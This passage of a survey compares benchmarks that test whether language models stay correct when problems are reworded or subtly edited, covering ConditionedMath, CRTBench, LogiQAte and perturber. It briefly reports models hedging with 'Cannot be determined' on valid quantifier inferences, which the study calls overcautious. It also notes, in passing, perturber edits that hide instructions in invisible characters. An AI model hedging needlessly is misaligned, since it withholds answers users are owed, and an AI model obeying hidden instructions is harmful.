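The reasoning models in RoR-Bench did no better on modified problems than other models. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that long reasoning can do harm. Their ConditionedMath benchmark adds an unusual condition to competition problems from MATH and AIME, a harder American contest. GPT-4o mini wrote 1,100 candidate problems, of which 84 remained after checks by o4-mini and a human expert.

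Several of the models they tested can run with or without extended reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. These are accuracies in percent:

| Model | AIME, without reasoning | AIME, with reasoning | MATH, without reasoning | MATH, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 |
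| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 |

Reasoning hurt the two Qwen models badly. The differences for Gemini and Claude are within the reported margins of error.

A model could score low because it missed the added condition or because it registered the condition and then overrode it. To separate the two cases, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution registered the condition, then calculated accuracy only over the solutions that did. On the AIME problems, Qwen3 235B scored 24.1% on this measure with reasoning and 46.2% without. Its solutions with reasoning often registered the condition but later abandoned it. Claude scored about the same with reasoning (57.0%) as without (57.8%).

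A puzzle from a companion set shows how this happens. It resembles the rabbit-breeding problem that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, except that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile, and calculated the usual growth.

Jang and colleagues call one version of this behaviour "input distrust", in which the model supposes that the problem contains a typo or a translation error. They tried three hints telling Qwen3 32B to trust the problem as written. Its accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, and the best hint brought it almost level with the same model without reasoning. They stress that the rigid behaviour persisted, and the model's accuracy did remain well below the 72.8% it scored on the original problems. But suspected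 misprints seem to explain more of the errors here than in RoR-Bench.

Cutting the reasoning short raised accuracy even more, to 51.5%, but it is useless as a general remedy because it lowered the score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

The quality of the items is again a concern. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reused ConditionedMath but kept only 52 problems after removing near-duplicates and those with ambiguous or ill-defined answers. If the original set had all 84 problems, more than a third were removed, although some of those may have been sound problems that resembled others.

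### Results from 2026

All the models in the RoR-Bench table are out of date. New results on the same puzzles would be hard to interpret because the puzzles have been public since April 2025, and a developer might have trained a model on them or on puzzles altered in the same way. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, show how misleading scores can be after such training in a related task, where a search program must find a reworded copy of a mathematics problem. They trained one program on examples made by the benchmark's own procedure and another on the same number of examples verified with algebra software. The first led by 45 points on the benchmark's easiest level, but by less than 10 on real problems that different countries printed in their own languages.

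They also found that search programs tend to rank a slightly edited problem with a different meaning above a thorough rewording with the same meaning. This is another case of similar wording outweighing a difference in meaning, though it can't explain the errors on RoR-Bench, because search programs don't solve the problems.

Familiar puzzles still misled some models in 2026. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models also recommended switching in a modified version where the contestant should not.

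With extended reasoning, the best recent models do much better on at least one test of this kind. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in each of 67 textbook problems so that the standard method no longer worked. One problem asks how fast the temperature changes when the air gets warmer towards the east. The edit replaces an "east wind", which brings warmer air from the east, with an "eastward wind", which brings cooler air from the west, so the answer changes from +0.001 to −0.001 °C per second. In 8 of 27 runs, models gave the old sign.

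The models wrote short programs to do the calculations, which reduces arithmetic slips. Ran and colleagues also worked out in advance what the old method would give for each edited problem, so they could tell when a model had used it and when it had made some other mistake. RoR-Bench's right-or-wrong scores can't make that distinction. To allow for differences in ability, they report how often a model failed an edited problem after solving the original:

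| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 3% |

Every model tested both with and without reasoning failed less often with it, whereas Jang and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3. Newer training may be the reason, but the problems differ too. An edited physics problem still looks like an ordinary one, so a model has less reason to treat the edit as a misprint than it does in a problem where rabbits are permanently infertile.

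The 3% figure is probably too low. GPT-5.5 itself proposed 62 of the 67 edits, and Ran and colleagues kept an edit only if a leading model could find the right answer, which removed the problems that the best models were most likely to get wrong. They call the figure a lower bound for this reason. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now have successors, so neither this 3% nor the 52-point average drop from 2025 measures how often the newest models fall back on a familiar solution.

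## CRTBench: one logical question in several equivalent forms

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduced CRTBench in July 2026. The benchmark rewrites the logic of a question, often by adding or moving negations, in ways that either keep the answer or reverse it predictably. RoR-Bench instead makes a small edit that changes the correct answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original CRTBench questions correctly, but it got a question right in all five forms only 60.3% of the time.

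### Rewriting a statement without changing its logic

Two statements are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same situations. "If it is raining, the ground is wet" is false only when it is raining and the ground is dry. "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" is also false only then, so the two are equivalent.

CRTBench uses four standard rewrites of this kind:

| Rewrite | Rule | Before | After |
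|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | P → Q ⇔ ¬Q → ¬P | All birds can fly. | Anything that cannot fly is not a bird. |
| Double negation | P ⇔ ¬¬P | The shop is open. | It is not the case that the shop is not open. |
| De Morgan's laws | ¬(P ∧ Q) ⇔ ¬P ∨ ¬Q | Ann did not bring both a hat and a coat. | Ann did not bring a hat, or she did not bring a coat. |
| Quantifier rewriting | ∀x P(x) ⇔ ¬∃x ¬P(x) | Every door is open. | There is no door that is not open. |

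The symbol → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is an x".

These rewrites are less likely than synonym swaps to change the correct answer by accident. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a law of logic to a formula and then translates the result into English. The new formula is certain to be equivalent to the original, but the translation may change its meaning. Most doubts about logical benchmarks concern this translation step.

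### BECEL: several kinds of consistency

An earlier benchmark had already separated different ways of being inconsistent. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, tested five kinds of consistency:

| Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Semantic | the same answer to a paraphrase |
| Negational | a different answer when the meaning is reversed |
| Symmetric | the same answer when two inputs swap places, as in CheckList's test of question pairs |
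| Transitive | if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Additive | if two texts get the same label, so does the text made by joining them |

The models Jang and colleagues tested are long obsolete, but the results are still informative. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa changed its answer on 13.2% of paraphrases, though it should have changed none. When one sentence was replaced by its opposite, RoBERTa kept its answer 83.5% of the time, though it should always have changed it. On SNLI, the failure rate for opposites was only 9.5%. Jang and colleagues attribute this lower rate to a shortcut, because about 68% of the SNLI training pairs with a negation in the second sentence had the label "contradiction".

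### How CRTBench works

CRTBench has 1,750 questions in 350 families, each with an original question and four reformulations. The families fall into seven categories of 50, including syllogisms, nested negations and conditional fallacies (such as concluding that an animal is a dog because it is a mammal and all dogs are mammals). The model has to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

In one family, every version states that it is raining, and the rest varies:

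| Form | Rule | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | (as in the original) | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | (as in the original) | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | (as in the original) | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

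The negation flip is a directional test, and the other three reformulations are invariance tests. The passive voice is a control, since it changes the grammar but not the logic. Families about De Morgan's laws or quantifiers replace one of these reformulations with their own rewrite.

Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026, and most of the models now have successors. For each reformulation, the table shows the percentage of families in which the model got both the original and that reformulation right.

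| Model | Original | All five forms | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
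| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewrites cause the inconsistency and surface rewording does not, but their results vary by model and by type of rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini clearly fits the conclusion, scoring 26 points lower on contrapositives than on the passive voice. The gap is only about a point for Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly lower on the passive voice than on contrapositives. The De Morgan rewrites, which are also logical, were easy for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% on them and the others scored 100%.

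### What family consistency measures

Occasional random slips are enough to make a strict score like family consistency lower than accuracy. If GPT-5.4-mini got each form right 98.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right in 0.989⁵ = 94.6% of families. The observed 60.3% is far below that, even with a margin of error of about five points, so occasional slips can't explain it.

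GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families but got only four of the original questions wrong. In at least 135 families, then, it answered the original correctly and at least one reformulation wrongly, so errors on the originals can't explain most of its failures either.

The low score comes mainly from two of the forms. When GPT-5.4-mini got the original right, it also got the contrapositive right 73.2% of the time (72.4 divided by 98.9). The corresponding figures are 85.5% for double negation, 95.7% for the negation flip and 99.8% for the passive voice. If errors on the different forms were independent, the model would pass a typical family with probability

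0.989 × 0.732 × 0.855 × 0.957 × 0.998 ≈ 0.59

This is close to the observed 60.3%, so family consistency adds little here to the accuracy on each form. Family consistency also depends on how many forms the benchmark includes, because each added form is another chance to fail, so a 60% score on families of five isn't comparable with 60% on pairs.

### Reasoning effort and "cannot be determined"

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Changing it from none to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. With the setting left at none, prompting the model to think step by step raised consistency only to 61.7%.

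For GPT-5.4, high effort left the total at 86.6%, but this hides large changes in both directions:

| Category | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or", "not") | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |

The other three categories didn't change. Without the quantifier families, high effort would have raised GPT-5.4 from 85.7% to 97.7%.

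On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" five times without reasoning and 119 times with it. All of these answers are wrong according to the labels. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging, in which the model treats valid inferences about "all" and "some" as undetermined.

Some of the labels may also be debatable. In modern logic, "All unicorns have horns" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't follow that some unicorn has a horn. In everyday speech, most people would assume that the group has members and accept the inference. A model that reasons longer might well apply the rule from modern logic. The paper prints none of its quantifier questions, so readers can't check whether any of them depend on this assumption. If many do, GPT-5.4's drop from 92% to 20% reflects the benchmark's labels more than the model's reasoning ability.

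### Whether the reformulations are what they claim to be

Gu and Chen reviewed all 350 original questions by hand, then audited the families for wrong labels and awkward wording. They did not measure how often independent annotators agreed, and they report no human scores.

CRTBench names the forms loosely. For example, one original question is "Is it true that cats are mammals?" The version labelled contrapositive is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The answer is still yes, but a contrapositive would be something like "If an animal is not a mammal, is it not a cat?" The version labelled passive asks whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate, which isn't in the passive voice.

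These items weaken the claim that CRTBench can trace a failure to a particular logical operation. The 72.4% score for contrapositives, for example, covers both real contrapositives and other indirect questions, and readers can't tell in what proportion. The family scores aren't wrong, though, because the items' answers are still correct.

The double negations have a different problem, which is that an English question starting with "Is it not …?" often invites agreement. "Is it not cold?" can mean "It's cold, isn't it?" Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured the effect on 29 models, using questions about words such as "probably" and "might". They asked each question once with "incorrect" or "invalid" and once with "not correct" or "not valid". With the second wording, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 63.2%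 to 29.8%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 58%.

CRTBench's question "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" opens in the same way. Someone who reads it as "The ground isn't wet, is it?" would say no, which CRTBench counts as an error. The capital letters favour the literal reading, and GPT-5.4-mini got most of these questions right, so the ambiguity probably explains only some of its errors on double negation. It doesn't explain the errors on contrapositives like the one about rain, where the question stays the same.

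### LogiQAte: several rewrites at once

CRTBench mostly applies one rewrite to a short question. LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions from February 2026, piles them up. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, had GPT-4o rewrite the premises of 272 logic problems, with instructions to apply at least four nested transformations to each premise. These are the accuracies without worked examples:

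| Model | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 69% |

The drop for o4-mini is hard to reconcile with its 96.9% family consistency on CRTBench. Nesting four rewrites must make a premise harder to follow, which could account for much of the difference. But some of the rewritten premises also no longer mean the same as the originals.

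In one problem, any video game that sells over a million copies enters a Top 10 list. The Legend of Zelda sold more than that, so it is on the list. The rewritten rule makes such sales "a necessity" for staying on the list, which means a game could sell over a million copies and still not be on it. GPT-5 answered that the conclusion didn't follow because a million sales was not sufficient. Borah and colleagues count this as an error in which GPT-5 reversed the rule, but the rewrite had already reversed it.

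In another problem, the fact that a wrestling team named Imperium has a feud becomes a statement that it is not the case that Imperium "does not avoid" the feud. The two negations cancel, so the rewrite means that Imperium avoids the feud. A third example turns "Humans are mammals" into a denial that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. An if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The rewrite therefore means that all humans are mammals, as intended, but also that something is not an animal.

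LogiQAte was checked more formally than CRTBench. Two computer science students verified each item, and they agreed closely on the rewritten logic problems (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But two people can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they know what the sentence is supposed to mean. Borah and colleagues also report that two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both the original and rewritten questions, so either faulty items are rare or the evaluators read them as intended rather than literally.

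GPT-5 lost 42 points on these problems, while the weaker GPT-4o lost only 12. Faulty rewrites might explain this difference, because they do the most harm to a model that follows the exact wording, but this is a guess without a recount of the items.

The other three parts of LogiQAte test something broader than logical equivalence. They replace numbers with planet names or coded strings, add detours to walking directions, and describe relatives in roundabout ways. Some of these descriptions are again inexact. For example, "brother" becomes "sister-in-law's husband", which could also mean the husband of one's wife's sister.

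### Rewritten rules in longer problems

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (October 2026) rewrote the rules in multi-step problems without changing the facts or the question. They used double negation, De Morgan's laws and material implication, which turns "if P then Q" into "not P, or Q". In the mixed version, a program picked a rewrite at random for each step.

CRTBench tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. Accuracy on the mixed version was up to 20 points lower than on the original, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed. Explaining the laws of logic in the prompt barely helped. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

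Unlike Gu and Chen, Liu and colleagues reran the original problems to measure how often answers change by chance. The share of answers that changed was about 20 percentage points higher after rewriting than after rerunning, which is good evidence that the wording matters. This difference may overstate the effect somewhat, because they reran only the originals, and a model's answers are likely to vary more from run to run on problems that are harder for it.

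The CRTBench paper also argues that the rewritten problems aren't simply harder, because added difficulty should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. In a comparison of the mixed version with the version that used only material implication, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right.

This argument doesn't work because it compares two rewritten versions. The percentages differ by 1.7 points, which means only that o3 was about equally accurate on both versions, as we would expect if they were equally difficult. The relevant comparison is between the original and a rewritten version, where accuracy dropped by as much as 20 points.

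Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous English. One rule has the form "If A or B, then C", where A is that Aurora collects videodisks, B is that she appreciates film history and C is that she contributes to film preservation. Material implication turns it into "It is not the case that A or B, or C". This is meant to say that either A and B are both false or C is true. But it could also mean that all three are false, which is untrue whenever Aurora does contribute, even though the original rule then holds. The sentence has only a comma in place of the brackets that make the formula unambiguous. Liu and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten sentences.

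The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more consistent by giving it a diagram of each problem's logical structure, which is identical for all equivalent wordings. With one training method, this cut the share of changed answers on the mixed version from 30.6% to 13.9%. Accuracy on that version rose only from 61.8% to 64.2%, and accuracy on the originals didn't rise, so in many cases the model had evidently become consistent by giving the same wrong answer to both versions.

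### Being right in both forms or merely agreeing

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep these cases apart. For a question with a yes-or-no answer and two equivalent forms, let *R* be the share of pairs where the model gets both right, *D* the share where it gets both wrong, and *U* the share where it gets exactly one right. Then:

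*R* + *D* + *U* = 1

average accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

agreement = *R* + *D*

Family consistency is the equivalent of *R* for five forms. BECEL's scores for paraphrases and swapped inputs measure agreement, so they also give credit for *D*.

Jiang and Zhai's October 2026 test concerns the order of people in a line. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to determine whether the person at one end is in front of or behind the person at the other. The second form rewords some of the statements, so "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". The lines range from 4 to 1,024 people. Longer lines mainly add text to search, because a single statement about a person at one end is enough to answer the question.

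With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had *R* = 56.8%, *D* = 10.5% and *U* = 32.7%. It answered 77.5% of questions correctly in the original form, but got more than a quarter of those wrong in the other form. GPT-5-mini's accuracy over all lengths was almost the same on the two forms, at 70% and 72%, but it got exactly one form right in about a third of pairs.

The experiment also separates the effect of a surface change from that of a logical one. Reshuffling the statements and names changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Turning all the statements round as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. This result agrees with Gu and Chen's conclusion, and it involves no negation.

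However, a change of vocabulary had a larger effect than either. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" throughout, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original form fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. Qwen3.5-27B now scored higher than GPT-4.1, although the logical structure was the same. Surface changes are therefore not always harmless, as the synonym tests on recent models also suggest, and the passive voice in CRTBench is only a mild example of such a change.

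Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 far more here than it did on CRTBench. High effort raised its agreement from 79.2% to 99.4% for lines of up to 1,024 people, and nearly every answer was correct. The questions allow only yes or no, so the model couldn't lose points by answering "Cannot be determined".

The weakness came back with 2,048 people, where the researchers also changed how they chose which statements to turn round. At high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94.0% of the originals right but only 65.0% of the rewritten versions, and its two answers agreed 67.0% of the time. At low effort, it got only 64.5% and 53.0% right, but its answers agreed 82.5% of the time, so a test that scored only agreement would have ranked low effort above high effort.

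## How the benchmarks compare

Eight benchmarks have come up in detail so far, and hardly any two of them measure the same thing:

| Benchmark | Kind of edit | Expected answer | Does the edit depend on a model's outputs? | Check on validity | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | templates, and edits to real text | same, shifted in a stated direction, or known in advance | no | the tester decides what to expect | failure rate |
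| TextFlint | 20 general and 60 task-specific edits | usually the same, sometimes reversed | no, except in its attack recipes | automatic scores; people rated grammar and plausibility | accuracy or F1 before and after |
| AdvGLUE | typos, word swaps, rephrasing, distractions, human-written items | the original label | yes, for about two-thirds of items | five annotators labelled each attacked item | accuracy or F1 on saved items |
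| PromptRobust | typos, word swaps and added text in the instruction | same | yes | five people read 100 edited instructions | loss relative to original accuracy |
| Brittlebench | typos, spacing, padding, paraphrase | same | no | a model judge, with experts on a smaller sample | accuracy drop; prompt share of variance |
| GSM-Symbolic | new names, numbers and clauses | same, or recalculated | no | researchers read ten versions of each template | average accuracy over 50 sets |
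| RoR-Bench | one word or phrase in a known puzzle | different, or no answer | no | at least one of six moderators read each pair | average accuracy over five attempts |
| CRTBench | logical rewrites | same, or reversed | no | the researchers audited the families by hand | family consistency |

PromptRobust and Brittlebench contain no edits that should change the answer, so they can't show whether a model wrongly keeps its answer when the correct one changes. RoR-Bench contains only edits that change the answer, so it can't show whether harmless rewording would also cause errors.

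### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer ten questions, and each question comes in five versions, an original and four rewordings. Model A fails questions 9 and 10 in every version and gets the rest right. Model B fails questions 1 and 2 in the original version, questions 3 and 4 in the first rewording, and so on, so it fails each question once. Both models score 80% on every version.

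| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each version | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy drop | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers that at least one rewording breaks | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Family consistency | 80% | 0% |
| Questions right in at least one version | 80% | 100% |
| Prompt share of variance | 0 | 1 |

Model B's accuracy drop is zero because each rewording makes two right answers wrong and two wrong answers right. In the last row, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. Model A gets each question either right in every version or wrong in every version, so none of its variance comes from the wording. Model B gets each question right in 80% of versions, so the variance within each question is also 0.16, and all of its variance comes from the wording.

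Model B's errors are spread unusually evenly across questions. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each version correctly would get all five versions right for about 0.8⁵ = 33% of the questions.

Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who asks each question once can expect either model to answer 80% correctly. Someone who asks all five versions and takes the most common answer gets all ten questions right with Model B, but only eight with Model A. If an attacker can choose the wording, Model A still gets eight right and Model B gets none.

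Published scores differ in the same way. Gu and Chen report 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, counting a question as failed if the model gets any of its five forms wrong. *Brittlebench* reports that GPT-5 lost 9.32 points, a figure that takes the worst result among six kinds of edit on each of six tests and averages them. Zhu and colleagues divide each loss by the original accuracy. These numbers can't be converted into one another. But researchers who publish a table of right and wrong answers for each question and version let readers calculate whichever score from the example above they need.

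### Edits that share a name

Two studies can report the same drop in score after making different edits under the same name, such as "typos". CheckList's typo test swaps one pair of neighbouring letters in a tweet. HELM tries to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, using only common misspellings. In Brittlebench the probability is 50%.

Tran built perturber at IBM Research to deal with this problem. Each of its edits has a name, a definition and fixed settings. For rule-based edits, the same text, settings and random seed always produce the same output, so two studies can use the same typos. The public release has 68 edits in 11 families, such as word-level changes, formatting and padding. One edit returns the text unchanged as a control. Tran marks another eight as outside the scope of robustness testing, including some that hide instructions in invisible characters.

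The tool makes one edit per call, so users who want several have to chain them, and the order can change the result. Putting "hello world" in title case and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first gives "Helloworld". In *Brittlebench*, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than single edits did, and the order of the edits also affected accuracy. A study that combines edits therefore needs to report their order as well as their names.

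A standard definition of an edit makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't make the edit realistic. One of perturber's "realistic" typos turns "Which is a chemical change?" into "hWahc is a chemical change?", which few people would type. The guarantee of identical output also doesn't cover paraphrases, because a language model writes them and may write them differently each time. Paraphrases may need standardising more than typos do, since the results of the two studies that reworded questions for Llama 3.3 70B differed tenfold. To standardise paraphrases, researchers would have to share the reworded text.

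One of Tran's edits, swapping easily confused words, shows Model B's pattern in a much milder form. It changed about fifty answers on each model but lowered the number of correct answers by only about ten on average.

On a single model, a net loss of ten questions could easily be luck. If fifty answers moved between right and wrong, each equally likely to move either way, the net change would be at least ten in one direction or the other about a fifth of the time. The fifty changes themselves are harder to attribute to luck. However, Tran took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, a kind of scoring that Hua, Tang and colleagues found unreliable. For some of the fifty, the top options may have been so close in probability that almost any disturbance would change the answer.

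### Scale and validity

Edits that follow a rule take almost no effort to produce. The median time for one perturber edit is about 24 microseconds, whereas producing RoR-Bench's 215 pairs of problems took 17 annotators and six moderators.

Much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from how the correct answer is established. After a typo, the old answer normally still applies, so a checker only has to see whether the question is still readable. After a change of meaning, someone has to work out the new answer and check that it is the only one. Yan and colleagues gave their annotators an example of a question with more than one reasonable answer. In a running race in space, nobody could hear the starting gun, but a model might reasonably assume that the race takes place inside a space station, where the gun would be audible.

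Adding more items doesn't correct for bad labels. Suppose a model answers 90% of both the original and the edited questions correctly, but 5% of the edited items have a wrong label. If the model never matches a wrong label by luck, its measured accuracy on the edited items is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, a drop of 4.5 points with no loss of robustness. The standard error from sampling is √(0.855 × 0.145/*n*), or about 3.5 points for 100 items and 0.35 for 10,000. A larger test therefore measures the false drop more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

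A lack of resources doesn't always explain why labels go unchecked. Gui and colleagues had three people rate a total of about 50,000 texts for grammar and plausibility. Asking for the correct answer instead would have taken longer per text, but a small fraction of the texts would have been enough to estimate how many labels were wrong.

Writing items by hand also has problems. In the AdvGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues accept that researchers can control the quality of handwritten datasets well, but point out that templates experts write for one task rarely suit another. They add that hired writers tend to take shortcuts, which narrows the range of language in the test. A small handwritten benchmark can therefore have correct labels and still miss most of what it was meant to cover.

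In *GSM-Symbolic*, one formula supplies the answer to all 50 versions of a problem, so most of the human work goes into 100 templates rather than 5,000 questions. Reading ten versions of each template is a good check on the whole benchmark, but a weaker check on any single template. If 12 of a template's 50 versions were faulty, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty.

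GSM-Symbolic also checks for wrong labels by rereading any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. This takes little work and focuses on the questions most likely to be mislabeled. It can miss a wrong label that matches a common mistake, because models that make the mistake will be marked correct. Rereading the flagged questions is better than deleting them, which would also remove the hardest valid ones.

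Many newer benchmarks use a model as the judge, which saves most of the labour, but approval rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the judging. GPT-5 approved 99.8% of Brittlebench's four riskiest word-level edits, while Llama 3.3 70B gave the word-level family in Tran's perturber a score of 74%, though that family includes the same four kinds of edit. Brittlebench asked its judge whether the edit had damaged information needed for the answer, whereas Tran asked whether the meaning was the same. Tran's word-level family also includes riskier edits, such as synonym swaps, and the judge saw edits of only six texts. Like robustness scores, validity rates therefore can't be compared between studies.

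### Defining robustness by linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that much of the trouble starts with the definition of robustness, which language researchers borrowed from image recognition. A tiny change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same. To apply this idea to text, researchers turn each word into a vector, so that a whole text becomes a point x. A model f is then robust at x if

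f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small distance. Most points within that distance don't correspond to any words, so a second version of the definition counts only the points that do. In effect, it asks whether the model's answer survives swapping words for their near neighbours.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska find both versions too narrow. A model that handles "the film was nice" as well as "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which has a different structure, so word-for-word swaps don't produce it. Both versions can also require the wrong behaviour. "Good" and "bad" often have similar vectors, and if these are within ε of each other, a model must give opposite reviews the same label to count as robust.

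Their alternative relies on an imaginary judge, the oracle, which always answers correctly and rejects any text that doesn't belong to the task, such as a risotto recipe among film reviews. A linguistic rule R turns a text s into a set of new texts S′, all of which the oracle accepts. For example, the rule for simple negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". Let p be the model's performance on s, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and let p′ be its performance on a text from S′. The model is semantically robust to R at s if

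average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance.

The new definition requires equally correct answers instead of identical ones. A program that answers "positive" to everything satisfies the older definition for any ε. It fails the new one at "the movie was good" because it gets all the negated versions wrong. The new definition therefore covers both fickle and obstinate errors.

To test the older definition, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks on film reviews. The networks classified about 90% of ordinary reviews correctly, but only 40% to 56% of template sentences containing negation, mixed opinions or sarcasm. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. They then used a training method that pushes a network to give the same answer for all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The simplest networks' accuracy on mixed opinions fell from 47% to below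 30%. Another type of network improved significantly on negation, from 38% to almost 50%, but was still no better than guessing.

This is a weak test of word swaps, though. The largest ε was 0.01, and the word vectors spanned a distance of about 3.17, so there may have been no other word within ε of a given word. The experiment by Chen, Ji and Evans is better evidence because they trained BERT on actual near-synonyms and found that it then missed more antonyms.

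La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested BERT without any robustness training. Like the small networks, it scored 90% on ordinary reviews, but it scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed opinions and 85% on sarcasm. They suspect that pretraining on large amounts of text explains most of the difference.

The benchmarks mostly support the criticism that limits on word swaps can allow changes that reverse a text's meaning and rule out good paraphrases. BertAttack reversed a review by swapping "hate" for "love", which changed one word in eight. That is 12.5% of the words, within AdvGLUE's automatic limit of 15%, so only the later human check could catch it. A good paraphrase could easily exceed the same limit. TextFlint's reversed reviews and CRTBench's negation flips follow linguistic rules instead, so they can expose obstinate errors, in which a model keeps its answer even though the meaning has changed.

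The cases also show that the new definition doesn't specify which rules to test. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska show that a rule can reproduce any set of word swaps, and adding a typo could be a rule as well, so a model might be semantically robust to typos and to nothing else. The definition also doesn't account for difficulty. When GSM-Symbolic adds conditions to the price of a phone call, p′ may fall below p − τ simply because the problem is longer. RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems fit the definition only if "no solution" counts as a valid answer, since the oracle would otherwise reject them.

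Averaging can also hide differences between models. In their experiments, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compare average accuracy on ordinary reviews with average accuracy on sentences that follow a rule. Model A and Model B both pass this test with τ = 0. The formal definition applies to one text at a time and separates them, because whenever Model B gets an original right, it gets only three of the four rewordings right.

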